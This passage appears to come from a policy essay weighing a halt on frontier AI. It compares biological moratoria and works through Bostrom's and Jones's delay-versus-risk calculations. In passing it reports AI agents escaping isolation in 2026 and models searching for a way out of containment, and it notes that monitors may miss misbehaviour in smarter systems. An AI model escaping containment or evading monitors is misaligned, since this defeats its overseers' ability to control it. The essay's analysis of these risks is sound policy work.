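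Investors have since become interested in embryo editing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three startups that in 2025 were considering starting pregnancies with edited embryos: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Preventive raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora, több cég is a génszerkesztett embriók* (2026). Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy* (2026) reports that Origin Genomics tests gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is illegal in the United States, but the ban depends on a budget clause that Congress has to renew every year.

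In May 2025, three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium because safety was uncertain and there was no ethical consensus (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium on* (2025)). They repeated the call, which has no legal force, in November after news reports about the startups.

The organisations also pointed out that few patients need embryo editing. Tie told NPR that hundreds of millions of people have the inherited diseases she hopes to prevent, but doctors can already test embryos and implant a healthy one. If both parents carry one faulty copy of the cystic fibrosis gene, each embryo has a one in four chance of the disease, so the chance that all of five embryos have it is (1/4)^5, or about 0.1 per cent. For Huntington's disease, where an embryo with one affected parent usually has a one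 in two chance of inheriting the gene, the figure is about 3 per cent. Among couples trying to avoid a disease, editing would matter most to those who cannot produce a healthy embryo, for instance because both have cystic fibrosis. Editing would be much more useful to parents who want a cleverer or stronger child, and many people fear it will be used for that.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. Nobody can make one yet, and experts think the first is 10 to 30 years away, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026).

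In December 2024, 38 scientists asked that nobody ever try. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they would often miss a mirror bacterium.
2. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it.
3. It could still grow, because some nutrients have no left or right form.
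4. It might therefore spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people.

The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria think that making one dependent on a laboratory chemical would not be enough, because it could evolve out of the dependence or somebody could engineer it away. Most of them were sceptical of the danger at first. Some were arguing against their own project, having shared a $3 million grant in 2019 to build mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

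The same article notes that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in their technical report. Nobody can fully test the argument without making the organism. Dean Ball sees the same problem with FLI's demand for a scientific consensus on superintelligence.

Institutions have acted quickly on mirror organisms, considering how distant the danger is. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for creating them, but does not yet cover private funding. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, but no binding worldwide ban exists. Ireland found no group known to be building a mirror organism.

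Anyone trying to create mirror bacteria would be hard to catch. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, expect few reliable early warning signs. They think some people might try because they reject the warnings, believe they can control the organism or want a weapon. Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring purchases of mirror DNA components, which would at least reveal careless buyers.

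The loss from not building mirror bacteria looks small, since chemists can make many useful mirror molecules without them. But according to a UK government science note, chemists cannot yet make some promising mirror drugs in quantity, and a mirror organism might do so. The loss would be much greater if a ban also covered the molecules, because more than 20 approved medicines already contain at least one mirror-image amino acid. Scientists therefore disagree about how early in the research leading to a mirror organism a ban should begin.

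### How AI compares

| | Recombinant DNA | Edited embryos | Mirror bacteria | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | New infections and cancers | Inherited damage, inequality | Mass death across species | Loss of control, possibly extinction |
| Who could break a halt | Any good laboratory | A fertility clinic with gene-editing skills | Nobody yet | A few companies now, more later |
| How others would notice | Publication | Announcement or a leak | Perhaps purchases of materials | Chips and electricity, if the run is large |
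| Value forgone | Months of some research | Small for most patients | Small | Possibly enormous |
| How long it held | Seven months | Three years, then one known breach | Two years, untested | Days or weeks, at single companies |

People do not always build whatever they can, and in that sense technology can be stopped. Many laboratories can edit a human embryo, but almost none has started a pregnancy with one. He Jiankui did, but his breach did not set off a race. Other scientists condemned him, China punished him, and laboratories resumed their restraint.

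People who think AI could be restrained in the same way can point to two reasons why it is easier to restrain than biology. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, whereas thousands of laboratories can edit a gene, and large training runs are much easier to find than edited embryos. Regulation in a few places can also slow a whole field, because skilled people and investors are concentrated there and do not simply move to countries without rules.

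Sceptics answer that AI pays far more, sooner, to far more people. I find this the best objection to the biological precedents. All three halts had a low C in the condition p × D > C, so they are weak evidence of whether people would keep a halt that cost them a fortune. Preventive's $30 million is about an eightieth of what Nvidia earned in one quarter from selling H200s and related chips to China. Most biologists also relied on public funders, who could enforce the rules by withholding grants, while the leading AI companies get money from customers and investors. Restraint has also lasted in nuclear power and geoengineering. American utilities started no new reactors between 1979 and 2012, and public opposition has blocked even small outdoor tests of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. But coal and gas could replace the reactors, and nobody was making much money from geoengineering.

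The number of actors is a weaker part of the objection. Millions of people use AI and would resist losing it, but hardly any of them could break a halt on frontier training, at least until better methods make such training much cheaper.

A halt on AI might also need to be much stricter than the one on embryo editing. He Jiankui's breach affected three children, and scientists could condemn it and carry on as before. Kalra and colleagues warn that mirror bacteria might become impossible to contain as soon as someone succeeds in making them, and people who fear superintelligence think the same of it. One known violation in eleven years is a success for a rule on embryo editing, but a single violation could be a catastrophe with mirror bacteria or superintelligence.

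Asilomar's compromise is also hard to copy. Biologists could lift their halt because they had bacteria weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory. AI developers can isolate a model too, but a model, unlike a weakened bacterium, can search for a way out, and OpenAI's agents escaped isolation more than once in 2026.

FLI's 2025 prohibition is the AI proposal closest to the mirror-bacteria call, because nobody has a superintelligence and no company yet depends on selling one. Bill Joy's call for relinquishment had the same advantage of coming early. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that mirror life should be easier to give up than nuclear weapons were, because nobody has made it and it offers little benefit. Only the first reason applies to superintelligence, since the companies trying to build it promise cures and great wealth. Biologists can also name the parts that a mirror bacterium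 needs, such as a complete mirror genome, and forbid those while still allowing smaller mirror molecules. AI researchers cannot yet name a part that a superintelligence would need but a useful model would not.

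## What a delay costs and what it could buy

Few people lost much by waiting when the biologists halted their work. A halt on AI could do great harm, mainly by delaying a superintelligence that might cure diseases that kill millions of people every year. The fourth premise of the action form concerns whether a halt is worth that harm, which can be partly calculated.

### The break-even rule

Assume that a halt holds and that work resumes when it ends. The delay is worth its cost if

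(fall in the probability of catastrophe) × (what a catastrophe would destroy) > (benefits lost during the delay).

The assumption most favourable to haste is that a safe superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it arrived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 per cent of the people alive. So a one-year delay would have to cut the risk of everyone's death by about three quarters of a percentage point to save as many people as it loses.

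The exact figure is a little lower, because a hasty launch that saved people from old age might then kill them in the catastrophe. If R is the risk without a delay and d is the share of people who die during it, the risk has to fall by more than d(1 − R)/(1 − d). With d at 0.75 per cent, this gives:

| Risk without a delay | Fall needed from a one-year delay | Share of the risk that must go |
|---|---|---|
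| 1% | 0.75 points | 75% |
| 5% | 0.72 points | 14% |
| 10% | 0.68 points | 7% |
| 20% | 0.60 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |

Someone who accepts the AI researchers' median estimate of 5 per cent should want a one-year delay if it would remove about a seventh of the danger, but someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent should refuse it even if it would remove all of the danger. A delay that doesn't reduce the danger would lose 62 million lives without any benefit, however dangerous AI is.

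If superintelligence does less than end death, a delay can be justified by a much smaller reduction in risk. Suppose it gave everyone who would have died that year only ten more years. The delay would then lose 620 million years of life. A catastrophe would take about 40 years from the average person, or 330 billion years in total, so cutting the risk by 0.2 percentage points would more than make up for the delay.

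The time it takes to deliver cures strengthens the case for delaying AI less than one might expect. If cures took ten years to test and distribute, a one-year delay would still make them arrive a year later, and the people they would have saved during that year, a decade from now, would die. Fewer would die only if ordinary medicine, or AI that already exists, could save some of them by then.

Counting future generations makes a much larger difference, because a catastrophe would prevent their lives altogether, while a year's delay would mostly postpone them. If nine future people are counted for every person now alive, the loss from a catastrophe is ten times as large, and the reduction in risk needed to justify the delay falls to less than a tenth of a percentage point.

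### Ten million years, or eight months

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, applied this reasoning to the settlement of space. He estimated that our local supercluster of galaxies could support 10^23 people, about ten billion around each star. On that estimate, every second of delay in settling it loses over ten trillion potential lives. He nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

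The argument depends on several assumptions that many people reject: that people who may never exist count as much as people who do, that the distant future matters as much as the present, and that a civilisation ten million years late would be as good as one that arrived on time. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that no democracy can use the argument, because it would require governments to cut the risk of extinction even if that meant extreme sacrifices for people now alive. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes.

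Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people who are alive now. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, that would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it now instead of never would then increase life expectancy as long as

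(1 − R) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

These limits are relevant to a permanent prohibition. They don't tell anyone to accept a 90 per cent risk that a year's work could halve. For that choice Bostrom derives the best delay, t, from the yearly death rate before superintelligence (m₀), the death rate after it (m₁), and the rate at which safety work reduces the risk (r):

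t = (1/r) ln[R(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is below 1, people should launch at once. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these results:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
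| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety work is neither very fast nor nearly useless. Other assumptions change the best delay moderately. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. Valuing each future year 3 per cent less than the one before lengthens it to 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years, and adding moderate caution about risking one's life raises it to 8.4.

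The model's assumed death rate matters more than these. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year. The actual rate is about 0.75 per cent, based on his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. It is lower because most people alive are young and few of them will die soon. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, using 0.75 per cent in his formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. That result somewhat overstates the case for waiting, since the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged. But his model still makes short delays look much more harmful than they are.

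People also differ in what they stand to gain. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch. Someone who thinks people have had a full life by 70 should want a later launch, because a catastrophe would stop the young from reaching that age. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks that extra years in old age can look unattractive because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure, and that old people often value those years highly even now. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

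In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for speeding up, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. A reader of the version on the discussion site LessWrong complained that the paper assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and that people will quote it in support of acceleration anyway. Bostrom answered that he does not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people, but wanted to see what follows from one part of a more complicated ethics. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means his results can't settle whether to halt AI.

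### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept to become richer. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. Under these assumptions, people should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. In the United States it is now worth about six times.

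How long it takes to reach ten depends on risk aversion, written γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and would have run a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start, under either value of γ.

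Jones also calculated the largest single risk worth taking for permanently faster growth, starting from 2 per cent growth and a life expectancy of 100 years.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10%, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer life justifies a much larger risk, because it offsets a risk of death directly. So the economic case for developing AI quickly depends mostly on medicine.

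Jones's limits, like Bostrom's 97 per cent, come from comparing using the technology with never using it. He acknowledges that waiting for a lower risk might be better than either. His model also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction and the certain death of 10 per cent of the population as equally bad, though he notes that many people think the chance of extinction is worse. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding a pause for safety work. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and the corrected version gives pauses longer than zero in some cases.

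Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), estimates how much money safety is worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's income. Jones assumed that the risk of extinction was 1 per cent over ten years and that spending could halve it. Even without counting future generations, the best policy was to spend 15.8 per cent of national income on safety every year. Across ten million simulations with other assumptions, the best share averaged 8.1 per cent, but it was zero in a third of them, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

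By the same value of life, lost income matters much less than lost cures. If a halt cost each American 5 per cent of a year's income, about $4,250, it would only need to cut the risk by 0.04 percentage points to be worthwhile. Poorer people would rightly want a larger cut, since they need the money more. But governments can also pay for safety research while development continues, so a halt has to reduce risk by more than the same sacrifice would without one.

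### Whether researchers could use the time

All of these calculations depend on how fast the risk falls during a delay, and nobody has measured that. Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that alignment researchers learn mainly by testing strong models. Bostrom similarly argues that until superintelligence exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have it, he expects a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. He therefore recommends developing it quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it widely.

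One reply is that a lot of safety work doesn't need a stronger model. Researchers can study how existing models work internally, build better tests and monitors, and secure the computers that models run on. OpenAI did some of this work during its stops in 2026. A halt on training would also free chips for safety experiments. But a monitor that catches misbehavior in today's models may miss it in a smarter one, so probably only some of the work done during a halt would carry over.

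Bostrom's pause is also badly timed, because it comes after developers have built the most dangerous system and while they are still learning whether they can contain it. The attack on Hugging Face showed that a model can do harm before it is released. Pausing before the last step in capability gives researchers a less informative but much safer model to study.

Diminishing returns limit how long any halt should last. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent, and safety work would remove a tenth of it in the first year, a twentieth of the remaining risk in the second and a fortieth of the remainder in the third. The first year lowers the risk by 2 points and the second by 0.9, both more than the break-even rule's requirement of about 0.6. The third lowers it by only 0.4, so on the assumption most favourable to haste, the halt should end after two years. Someone who counts even one future person for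 each living person should extend it for a third year.

### A halt that never ends

Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could turn into a permanent ban. When it is due to end, people may decide to wait a little longer, and they may make the same decision every time. The people in charge will also usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they will have less reason to hurry than those who are. A halt that lasts until somebody proves a new system safe, as FLI's prohibition would, could become permanent in the same way.

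If superintelligence would end death, a permanent ban would be almost as bad for people now alive as extinction. A 1 per cent chance that a one-year halt became permanent would therefore mean that the halt had to reduce extinction risk by about 1.75 percentage points, rather than 0.75, to be worthwhile. Bostrom's 2003 argument doesn't remove this concern, because he also counted a permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe.

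However, unlike extinction, a ban can be reversed. Even under a permanent ban, people would still live the lives they expect now, and their children would live after them, which most people would consider far better than everyone dying at once. Moratoria also end in different ways. The halt on recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, but in 1963 the three countries agreed to an indefinite ban on above-ground tests, which few people regret.

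A halt could also expire automatically unless governments voted to renew it. This would make a permanent halt less likely, but the halt might end before anyone had made the technology safe. Better enforcement makes a halt more likely to last too long. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, and sees more danger of it under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion.

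### The power to enforce it

Enforcement could also do harm of its own. Bostrom lists a stronger apparatus of control, which might push the world towards totalitarianism, and exemptions for national security, which would move AI work from companies into secret military programmes. These dangers vary with the kind of halt:

- A leading company that uses up its own lead needs no new authority, and its pause ends when a rival catches up. But leads are only a few months long.
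- A government moratorium can last longer, but it is more likely to exempt the military and to outlive its purpose.
- An international prohibition could cover military work too. If its enforcement is strict, nobody can develop AI anywhere, which makes permanence and global tyranny more likely. If it is loose, the least cooperative states carry on.

The draft treaty's supporters reply that continued development would concentrate power too, but an inspectorate could still do harm. How much policing a halt needs depends heavily on how long it lasts. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. A ban lasting decades would need far more intrusive inspection as training methods improved.
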